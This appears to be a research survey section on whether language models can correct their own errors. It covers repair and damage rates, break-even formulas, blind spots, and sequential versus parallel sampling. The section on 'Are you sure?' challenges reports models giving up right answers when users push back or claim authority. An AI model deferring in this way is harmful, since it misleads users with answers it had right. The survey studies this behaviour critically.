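| Accuracy on the 500 problems | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions it judged wrong | 17 of 30 | 137 of 168 | 15 of 148 |
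| Repaired when asked to check and correct | 5 of 30 | 45 of 168 | 43 of 148 |
| Repaired with its own guess at the location | 8 of 30 | 26 of 168 | 19 of 148 |

These counts give repair rates of 17%, 27% and 29%. The paper calls the strongest model's low rate the accuracy-correction paradox. It attributes the low rate to such a model being left with harder errors, and supports this with labels the models gave their own mistakes. By these labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were slips in calculation, while most of DeepSeek's were faults in logic or in reading the problem.

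The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought its repair rate level with GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (6–35% for DeepSeek and 20–34% for GPT-3.5). The explanation also fits Claude poorly, since it had the highest repair rate even though only 37% of its errors were calculation slips.

Claude accepted 90% of its wrong solutions, yet fixed 29% of them when asked to check and correct them. A model can evidently replace a wrong answer without first saying it is wrong, perhaps by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may be weak evidence that it can recognise its errors, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

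The location hints lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude. The models supplied these locations themselves, and a wrong location can lead a model to revise a correct step. The result therefore does not contradict Tyen and colleagues, whose locations came mostly from people.

### Is checking easier than answering?

A model could be a poor judge of single answers and still gain from its own judgement over many. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured that gain. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored each one, and the program discarded those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all of them:

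gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

The model f writes the answers, the model g checks them, and û_g is the score g gives. The weight w turns that score into a decision to keep or discard the answer, and J is average accuracy. In self-checking, f and g are the same model. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, so a model that makes few errors can still have a large relative gap.

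Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It keeps 32 right and 24 wrong answers, so accuracy rises from 40% overall to 57% among the answers it keeps, a gap of 17 points. The gap on a question is positive whenever the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, which can happen even if checking is no easier for the model than answering.

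On school and competition maths, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. The smallest models had no positive gap under almost any scoring method, although they answered some questions correctly.

Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but on 4-by-4 puzzles the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained nothing from checking its answers. The 72-billion-parameter version gained 17 points on a starting accuracy of 8.8%. The smaller model's result supports the objection by Stechly and colleagues that computational complexity is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a language model, but the larger model's gain shows that a model can benefit from easier checking once it reasons well enough.

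On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even for a model that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because someone who doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against.

They also paired different models as writer and checker. For a fixed checker, the gap shrank as the writer became stronger, which fits the idea that stronger models make subtler errors. But when models checked themselves, the relative gap grew with training compute under the more stable scoring methods, so better judgement more than made up for the subtler errors. This counts against a general accuracy-correction paradox, but they tested filtering samples rather than rewriting them, and used only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

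### Facts the model can confirm but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap between confirming facts and producing them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and after further training on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to confirm it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

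Current commercial models show a similar gap. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Part of that difference arises because guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a score. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

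The disagreement with Song and colleagues probably comes from who supplied the wrong answers. In the trivia test the model judged its own answers, which it had already found likely, whereas in the basketball test the researchers made up the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues have evidence that models find plausible wrong answers harder to reject. When asked about positions in the American singles chart, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Self-correction is more like the trivia test, so a model that reliably catches a user's false claims may still miss its own.

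### The same error in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because the errors appear in their own text. Each item contains a question and a wrong answer or solution. In one version the error stands in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other it stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The wording is otherwise identical. The blind spot is

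1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is 0 if it recovers from an error equally often in the user's message and in its own turn, and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own turn. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to 65.2% of altered GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.97.

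Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The items ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to competition maths. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models could often reach the right answer, so Tsui concludes that they contained the knowledge needed to correct the error but did not use it.

Three interventions support this reading:

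- Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training.
- Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 worked examples that include corrections reduced it by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside maths, so the model is unlikely to have improved by learning new maths.
- Tsui also computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two positions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own turn. On the GSM8K items this raised Llama's success from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

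"Wait" barely moved the internal activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text to reconsider after such words. These words are rare in common instruction datasets, where the median example has none, compared with 170 in one dataset written by reasoning models. The blind spot measured in reasoning models was close to zero and sometimes negative.

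These results are less decisive than the percentages suggest. When the error is in the user's message, the model replies in a new turn and can solve the problem from the beginning. When the error is in the model's own turn, the answer is already finished, and the most likely next step may be to stop. Some of the blind spot could therefore be a tendency to stop, which "Wait" prevents. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

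Part of the improvement after training also comes from the formula. On the GSM8K items, Llama's success rate on errors in its own turn rose to 36.3%, but its success rate on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If the second rate had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. Because every planted solution was wrong, the benchmark also can't measure how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones.

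### Planted errors and natural ones

The biggest doubt is whether these errors resemble the ones a model makes naturally. Someone else wrote these errors, often into solutions to problems that the model could solve, whereas a model's natural errors occur where its own reasoning failed.

Tsui therefore collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Each sample contained 76 to 274 errors.

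Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They inserted an arithmetic error into the chain of thought of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the error went uncorrected in the visible reasoning but the final answer was still right. When the models' reasoning went wrong without interference, the final answer was right in only about 7% to 11% of cases, based on the paper's figures.

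Planted errors are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much a better prompt could improve self-correction. If a model can usually solve a problem, a planted "3 + 4 = 6" differs from what it would have written, so it can use its own solution to correct the error. When the model makes an error itself, the error may be the step to which it assigns the highest probability, regardless of who appears to have written it.

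Both sides of the dispute between missing and unused knowledge are therefore partly right. The small models could have corrected at least 4% to 11% of their natural errors but did not. The true share may be higher, because another prompt or more training might reveal further knowledge. But presenting the mistake as someone else's was not enough to correct roughly nine errors in ten. A habit of reconsidering cannot repair those errors unless the extra reasoning also finds a solution that the model missed before.

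### Signals that the model does not report

A model might also contain information about an error without using it when it judges its own answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information that guides which conclusions it keeps, and the information available when it assesses itself. A test of what a model reports covers only the third.

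Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. Using the model's stated confidence to tell the two apart achieved 67%. On average, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

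The classifier did poorly when Yuan and colleagues used it to choose among 12 solutions. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for voting and 88% for perfect selection. One likely reason is that the classifier responds partly to how hard a question is, which helps to predict which questions a model will get wrong but not to choose between two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in the reasoning, internal activity adds little to predictions across questions once they account for difficulty. Internal activity does still help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

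The models also rarely repaired their errors. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose which solutions a model should retry, accuracy rose by only one point, from 60% to 61% for one model and from 70% to 71% for another. Even with perfect detection, revision fixed only about one wrong answer in 30 or 40. Yet when the same models produced 12 separate samples per problem, at least one was right for about 90% of the problems. The models could often solve problems that they failed to fix by revising, so detecting errors was not the only difficulty here.

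### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own conversation, a fresh session should help. *Cross-Context Review*, by Song (March 2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*), found that a fresh session caught planted errors about as well as a single review in the original session and better than a second review in that session.

Giving a fresh session the original request along with the work did not improve its review, which scored 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for the work alone. The fresh session came first in only one of three runs, and Song excluded one run of the original-session review because its records might not be genuine model output. The fresh reviews were also in English and the repeated ones in Korean, so the conversation history was not the only difference.

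The result gives little support to the idea that a model's own conversation is the main obstacle to finding errors. But it is only a weak test of the blind spot, because every condition included an explicit request for a review, whereas Tsui's models had to start correcting without being asked.

### An experiment that could settle it

The studies above each vary one part of the problem. Tyen and colleagues supplied the location of errors but did not change who appeared to have made them, and Tsui did the reverse. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training can improve a model's judgement of its own proofs, but not how much of that judgement was already there. A decisive experiment would combine these conditions on natural errors:

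1. Ask a current model each of several hundred new problems 20 times, and keep those it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Its right attempts show that it can solve the problem.
2. Take one right and one wrong solution to each, and have people mark the first faulty step.
3. Show every solution in the model's own turn, in a user's message and in a fresh session. Use the same neutral request and token limit throughout, since a user who expresses doubt adds pressure to change the answer.
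4. In separate runs, add no help, add a statement of whether the solution is right, or add the location of the mistake.
5. Record the model's verdict, the step it blames and its new answer. For comparison, let it answer the question again without seeing any solution.

If a model has the knowledge to recognise its errors but doesn't use it, moving a solution out of the model's own turn should make it reject more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. If it can't detect its errors, moving the solution should change little, but telling the model which solutions are wrong should make its revisions better than fresh attempts. If it can detect errors but not locate them, its revisions should be better than fresh attempts only when it is told where the errors are. If its revisions are no better even then, the model lacks the ability to repair errors. Running the same test before and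 after correction training would show which of these abilities the training changed.

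## Why a revision can turn right answers into wrong ones

A model that misjudges its own answers will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. A short formula gives the point at which revision spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and one revision has repair rate r and damage rate d. Repairing wrong answers adds (1 − p)r to accuracy, and spoiling right ones subtracts pd. The net change is

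(1 − p)r − pd.

The two terms are equal when p = r/(r + d). Revision raises accuracy that starts below this value and lowers accuracy that starts above it.

With r = 0.30 and d = 0.04, the break-even point is 0.30/0.34, or 88.2%. A model that starts at 50% gains 15 points and loses 2, so it rises to 63%. A model that starts at 95% has few errors to repair. It gains 1.5 points, loses 3.8 and falls to 92.7%. The last column below gives the highest damage rate that a repair rate of 30% can offset:

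| First accuracy | After one revision | Highest tolerable damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.0% | 30% |
| 75% | 79.5% | 10% |
| 88.2% | 88.2% | 4% |
| 95% | 92.7% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 95.3% | 0.3% |

A stronger model therefore needs a much lower damage rate to benefit from revision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states that revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the damage rate, where p is the accuracy before revision. That factor is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the revision repairs every error. A model that starts with few right answers can tolerate a high damage rate, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on HLE.

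Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model–benchmark pairs, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Three of the results, with the break-even points that their rates imply, were:

| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even point | Change in points |
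|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with so many more right answers. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model, but it gained accuracy because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. The 8B model's first score is suspiciously low for that model on school arithmetic, so much of its gain may come from a weak first attempt.

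A program could ask for a revision only when the first answer looks doubtful. Suppose it requests revisions for a share u of the wrong answers and a share v of the right ones. If r and d are the same for those answers, the change in accuracy is (1 − p)ur − pvd. For the model at 95%, with u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, the loss of 2.3 points becomes a gain of 0.14 points.

In practice this selection is unreliable. Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that every classifier was tested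 on separate data. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) found one promising case for selective revision among 25 model–task pairs, and a rule fixed in advance gained only half a point there.

### Repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the same accounting to many rounds. Let p_t be the accuracy after t revisions. The right answers after each round are the earlier right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

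p_t = (1 − d)p_{t−1} + r(1 − p_{t−1}) = r + (1 − r − d)p_{t−1}.

Write p* for r/(r + d). Subtracting p* from both sides gives

p_t − p* = (1 − r − d)(p_{t−1} − p*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from p* by the same factor, and after t rounds

p_t = p* − (1 − r − d)^t (p* − p_0).

When r + d lies between 0 and 1, the power shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches p*. This limit is the break-even point for a single revision, because accuracy stays constant when repairs and damage cancel out, even though individual answers still change. In the worked example, at 88.2% accuracy, each further round turns 3.5% of all answers from wrong to right and another 3.5% from right to wrong.

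An oracle that stops the revision of every right answer sets d to zero. The limit becomes 100%, and the solution becomes p_t = 1 − (1 − r)^t (1 − p_0). With r = 0.30, and d = 0.04 where there is no oracle, accuracy in per cent develops as follows:

| Rounds | From 50% | From 95% | From 50%, oracle | From 95%, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 92.7 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 91.2 | 75.5 | 97.6 |
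| 3 | 77.2 | 90.2 | 82.9 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

A damage rate of only 4% makes little difference to the weaker model in the first round, but it eventually leaves both models almost 12 points below the oracle.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight benchmarks, though not on every combination. They estimated the rates from one revision, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds. They don't quantify the error, but the plotted curves lie close together, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. Because the rates came from the first revision, the prediction for that round fits largely by construction, and the real test is the four rounds after it.

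In another test, they chose Llama 3 8B's first answers so that its starting accuracy varied from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point.

They write that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. But each limit applies to a particular model, prompt and set of questions, and training can raise it. In the SCoRe results of Kumar and colleagues, the rates on MATH imply a limit of about 24% before training and about 86% afterwards.

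### Whether the rates stay constant

The solution assumes that r and d are the same in every round. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama 3 8B and found both rates nearly constant. The model saw only its latest answer, which is a good reason to expect constant rates for any one question.

The assumption of a constant repair rate is less safe for a whole benchmark, because some questions are harder to repair than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers and an oracle stops revision once an answer is right. On 50 of the questions, each revision has a 50% chance of success, and on the other 50 it never succeeds. On average, the first round repairs 25 of 100 wrong answers, the second 12.5 of 75, and the third 6.25 of 62.5. The repair rate falls from 25% to 17% to 10%, although the model and the questions have not changed. Extrapolating from the first round's 25% would predict 58 repairs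 after three rounds instead of 44, and eventually 100 instead of 50. Revision with an oracle therefore leads to 100% accuracy only if the model has some chance of repairing every wrong answer.

Reitich tested how well rates carry over between kinds of question. Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. The same formula applies, although this isn't self-revision. When the new problems had the same mix of difficulty, one pair of rates for all problems predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When all the new problems came from a single difficulty level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

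Reitich also added a second step in which a third model checked and fixed Mistral's revised answers. Combining the average rates for the two steps overestimated the final accuracy by 11 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic and by 12 on pairs of linear equations. Using rates measured separately for each kind of problem cut these errors to 6 and 2 points. The formula is exact for the answers used to measure its rates, but forecasting accuracy on other questions requires measuring the rates again.

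### When a question works like a denial

Some damage comes from the request itself. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, asked ten models to choose an answer on seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The wording mattered a great deal:

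| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user says a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

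Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random. But the difference was too small to prevent a net loss for models that were mostly right, because they had many more right answers to lose. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but 88.4% of its initial answers were right. On those averages, it lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy by changing right answers and could have gained at most 3.5 if every changed wrong answer had become right.

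These models are now old, and some of the challenges contained a false claim, so those challenges tested deference as much as self-correction. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a milder request, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine models tested lost accuracy on BoolQ. The damage rate was 7.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 11.3% for GPT-4o, 13.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, 34.0% for GPT-3.5 and 58.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

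To see why a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one, one study compared the effects of "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." inside Llama 3 8B. At each layer, it estimated how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. The two prompts produced very similar curves, so asking this model whether it is sure can affect it much like telling it that it is wrong.

They also removed parts of the conversation and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. When a model overturned a right answer, the largest contribution most often came from the request to reconsider. When the model kept the right answer, the original question mattered more. Repeating the question after the request reduced the damage rate from 11.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy still fell for both models.

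Fine-tuning on ten examples, or four for Llama, eliminated the damage. Every example showed a model keeping a right answer, so the training could also have taught the models never to change anything. The published accuracies allow a check, because on yes-or-no questions they determine the repair rate:

| Model | Damage rate before | Repair rate before | Damage rate after | Repair rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
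| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 29% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.0% | 52% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 68% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4o kept most of its ability to correct errors. The other two models had changed answers largely regardless of whether the answers were right, and after training they almost stopped changing them.

Repeated challenges made the instability worse. Over ten rounds of one conversation, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of questions. It had changed about 39% of its answers in the first revision. At that rate, it would have averaged about four changes per question over ten rounds, so the rate must have risen as the conversation continued. The theory of repeated revision doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model sees only its latest answer.

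On longer tasks the damage rates were higher still. In a simulated household, GPT-4o failed on 76.6% of the tasks that it had completed the first time. For o1-mini the figure was 92.3%, although that is only 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failures:

- The model keeps writing plans without acting. In these failed attempts, o1-mini wrote "think" 15.4 times on average, compared with 5.3 in normal ones.
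- The prompt grows so long that the model no longer uses the right command format, for example writing "in" where the simulator requires "in\on".
- The model tries to improve on a success. After moving two pillows to a sofa one at a time, it tried to pick up both together, which the simulator forbids.

These comparisons don't establish causes. An agent that is already stuck will also write more plans and accumulate a longer prompt.

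The wording of the revision instruction affects newer models too. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers. Average accuracy fell under all five. The neutral instruction did the least harm, and more forceful instructions to switch answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

### Room to work before answering

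In both studies of "Are you sure?", the models had little room to check their answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, the typical reply to a challenge was 36 words. On BoolQ, Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer only yes or no, although reasoning models could still think first.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varied the length directly. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a token limit, after which Lee read its final choice from the probabilities of the four letters. This way of reading the answer ensures that a reply cut off by the limit still counts as a choice. The results, with the break-even points that follow from the rates, were:

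| Model and benchmark | Token limit | First accuracy | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even point | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
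| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 85.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93.2% | +3.9 |

The longer limit reversed the result, mainly because revision corrected more wrong answers. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as before in two of the pairs and more often in the third. Qwen3 4B still replaced 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

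However, the models had to choose their first answer without writing any reasoning. The long reply was their first chance to work through the question, so the gain may come from ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Huang and colleagues' objection to weak first prompts applies here too. Lee's results show that short replies prevent repairs, but not that a challenge improves an answer the model has already reasoned about.

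Lee also tested whether giving up a right answer and correcting a wrong one depend on the same internal signal. The steps were:

1. Record the model's internal activity after the challenge and before the reply.
2. Using only questions that the model first got wrong, train a simple classifier to predict whether it will change its answer.
3. Apply the classifier to questions that the model first got right, and check whether it predicts which answers the model will abandon.

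If a general tendency to change answers drives both behaviours, the classifier should work on both groups. With short replies it did, ranking an abandoned right answer above a retained one in 57% to 69% of pairs, against 50% by chance, depending on the layer and which of the three models was tested. It also improved predictions based on the model's confidence in its first answer. With long replies, it didn't improve those predictions for any of the models. The recorded activity comes before the reply and doesn't depend on the token limit, so the difference must come from what the model writes afterwards.

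Making a model less likely to change its answers can reduce repairs as well as damage. Lee shifted the internal activity of Qwen3 4B in the direction associated with keeping right answers, while making it reply without reasoning. Damage fell from 6.1% to zero, but repairs fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. Reducing the repair rate r and the damage rate d by the same proportion doesn't help much, because the limit r/(r + d) stays the same and the model only moves towards it more slowly. A useful remedy has to reduce damage by a larger proportion than repairs.

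### Answers that disappear

Some revisions are counted as turning a right answer into a wrong one even though the model never changed its answer. A grading program marks a response wrong if it finds no answer in it, for instance because the model reached its token limit. This happens when the first response had a readable right answer and the revision has none. The same grading error can make a revision look like a correction when only the first response was unreadable, even though the model's conclusion stayed the same.

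Chen and colleagues separated these effects by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts:

- Changed answers: both responses are readable, and an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
- Recovered answers: the first response was unreadable, and the revision contains a right answer.
- Lost answers: the first response was right, and the revision is unreadable.

The study ran eight model–task pairs under two sets of prompts. The first set often led models to run out of tokens or copy a placeholder instead of filling in an answer. The second used worked examples, shorter reviews and larger token limits. With the first set, revision lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B on GSM8K by 6.8 points, and unreadable answers accounted for 6.5 of those points. With the second set, revision raised accuracy by 1.0 point, mostly because more answers were readable. A researcher who looked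 only at total accuracy could have reported that revision harmed or helped the same model on the same task, depending on the prompts.

The largest apparent gain in the main experiments was 14.5 points, for Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU, but changed answers accounted for only 0.8 points. To check this, the researchers forced the model to add a single answer letter to each of its existing responses, and the gain shrank to 5.3 points. Across the eight pairs with the most unreadable answers, forcing a letter closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to changed answers. Forcing a letter is a new request to the model, so it may not reveal exactly what the model had concluded.

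Revision still caused real errors in the smallest models. In five of six tests of models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, it changed 7% to 20% of readable answers and lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. On the same benchmarks, models with 4 or 9 billion parameters changed at most 3.1% of theirs. Chen and colleagues had asked for a neutral review of an answer that already included reasoning, and under those conditions the larger models rarely spoiled or corrected an answer.

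Token limits complicate results for reasoning models too. Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216 after revision, which corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. But 650 of the model's first chains of thought and 546 of its revised ones hit the token limit before they finished, so these counts don't show how often it would reverse an answer after completing its reasoning.

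A lost answer is easier to fix than a rewritten one, because the program can keep the first answer whenever the revision returns nothing usable. In the October 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, this would have reversed the only loss from revision on programming tasks, which occurred when a truncated critique led to an empty submission.

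## Whether seeing an earlier attempt narrows the search

A program can undo much of the damage from revision by keeping every version of an answer and using a good checker to choose one, but only if at least one version is right. Gu and colleagues found that chains of revisions did worse than separate attempts, even with reasoning models, although having an earlier attempt to build on should help. They tested three explanations for this result.

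### Eight attempts in a row

The main maths test was AIME 2025. The models were two sizes of Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. Gu and colleagues ran chains of eight attempts and repeated each chain eight times. Each new attempt could draw on earlier written solutions, but not on the full chains of thought behind them. For parallel sampling, they drew 64 solutions to each question and took votes over random subsets.

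Parallel sampling performed better, most clearly for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The design of the chain mattered less. Models did slightly better when they saw only the latest solution instead of all of them, and "Please re-answer." worked better than asking them to find and fix problems. When asked to find and fix problems, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain went on.

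The programming experiment used 167 LiveCodeBench problems. For parallel sampling, the researchers ran each program on the public tests and on extra tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then returned the program that passed the most. In the chains, the model either reviewed its own program or received error messages from the public tests. Parallel sampling again did better than the chains, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash its lead was largest on the hard problems. Further attempts improved that model's results when it saw only its latest program, but not when it saw all its earlier ones.

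These comparisons count solutions rather than tokens. Later attempts in a chain are shorter, so the chains also use fewer tokens than one would expect from the number of solutions.

### Selection, length or exploration

The first explanation is that parallel sampling does better because it ends with a vote or a score. To test this, Gu and colleagues gave the chains the same step. On AIME, voting made the chains' results steadier but not higher. The researchers then assumed a perfect verifier, which makes accuracy equal to coverage, and parallel sampling's lead remained or grew.

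On LiveCodeBench, using the public and generated tests to choose programs narrowed the gap between chains and separate attempts, especially for the DeepSeek models, because it recovered correct programs that the chains had later broken. When the hidden tests were used instead, the gap widened again because the separate attempts contained more correct programs. This is evidence that the order of attempts matters even with a good checker.

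The second explanation is that long prompts make models worse, but a chain that carries only the latest solution adds just one or two thousand tokens and still does worse than parallel sampling. Gu and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by putting up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.2% of single attempts right without the padding and 63.2% with the full amount. Its best-of-eight score was 77.8% in both cases. At the lengths in between, its best-of-eight results ranged from 125 to 133 problems solved out of 167, with no downward trend. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, at least for this model. The test reveals little about the effect of the prompt's content, since a model can ignore unrelated code more easily than a plausible wrong solution.

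Reduced exploration is the remaining possible explanation. When the models could see earlier solutions, they used far fewer thinking tokens, averaging under 2,000 in some chains. Gu and colleagues call this "laziness", but a finished solution in the prompt may simply make a short chain of thought more likely.

One AIME problem is to count the triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷, and give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. Qwen3-14B assumed that sums of three cubes are spread evenly over all possible remainders, which gives 3¹⁸ / 3⁷ = 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples and the answer 147. The assumption is false because, for example, a sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9. The correct answer is 735. The model's seventh and eighth solutions make the same assumption in nearly the same words.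 Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a similar way on a programming problem. Its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts contained the same program, even though the same public test kept returning an error message.

To check whether such cases were typical, Gu and colleagues converted the solutions into vectors and measured how similar they were, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With one of their two embedding models, the averages were:

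| Model and task | Separate attempts | Chain, latest solution in view | Chain, all solutions in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maths | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-14B, maths | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

The solutions in a chain were more alike in every comparison. This similarity is a problem when the first answer is wrong, but a chain that starts with a right answer ought to keep it.

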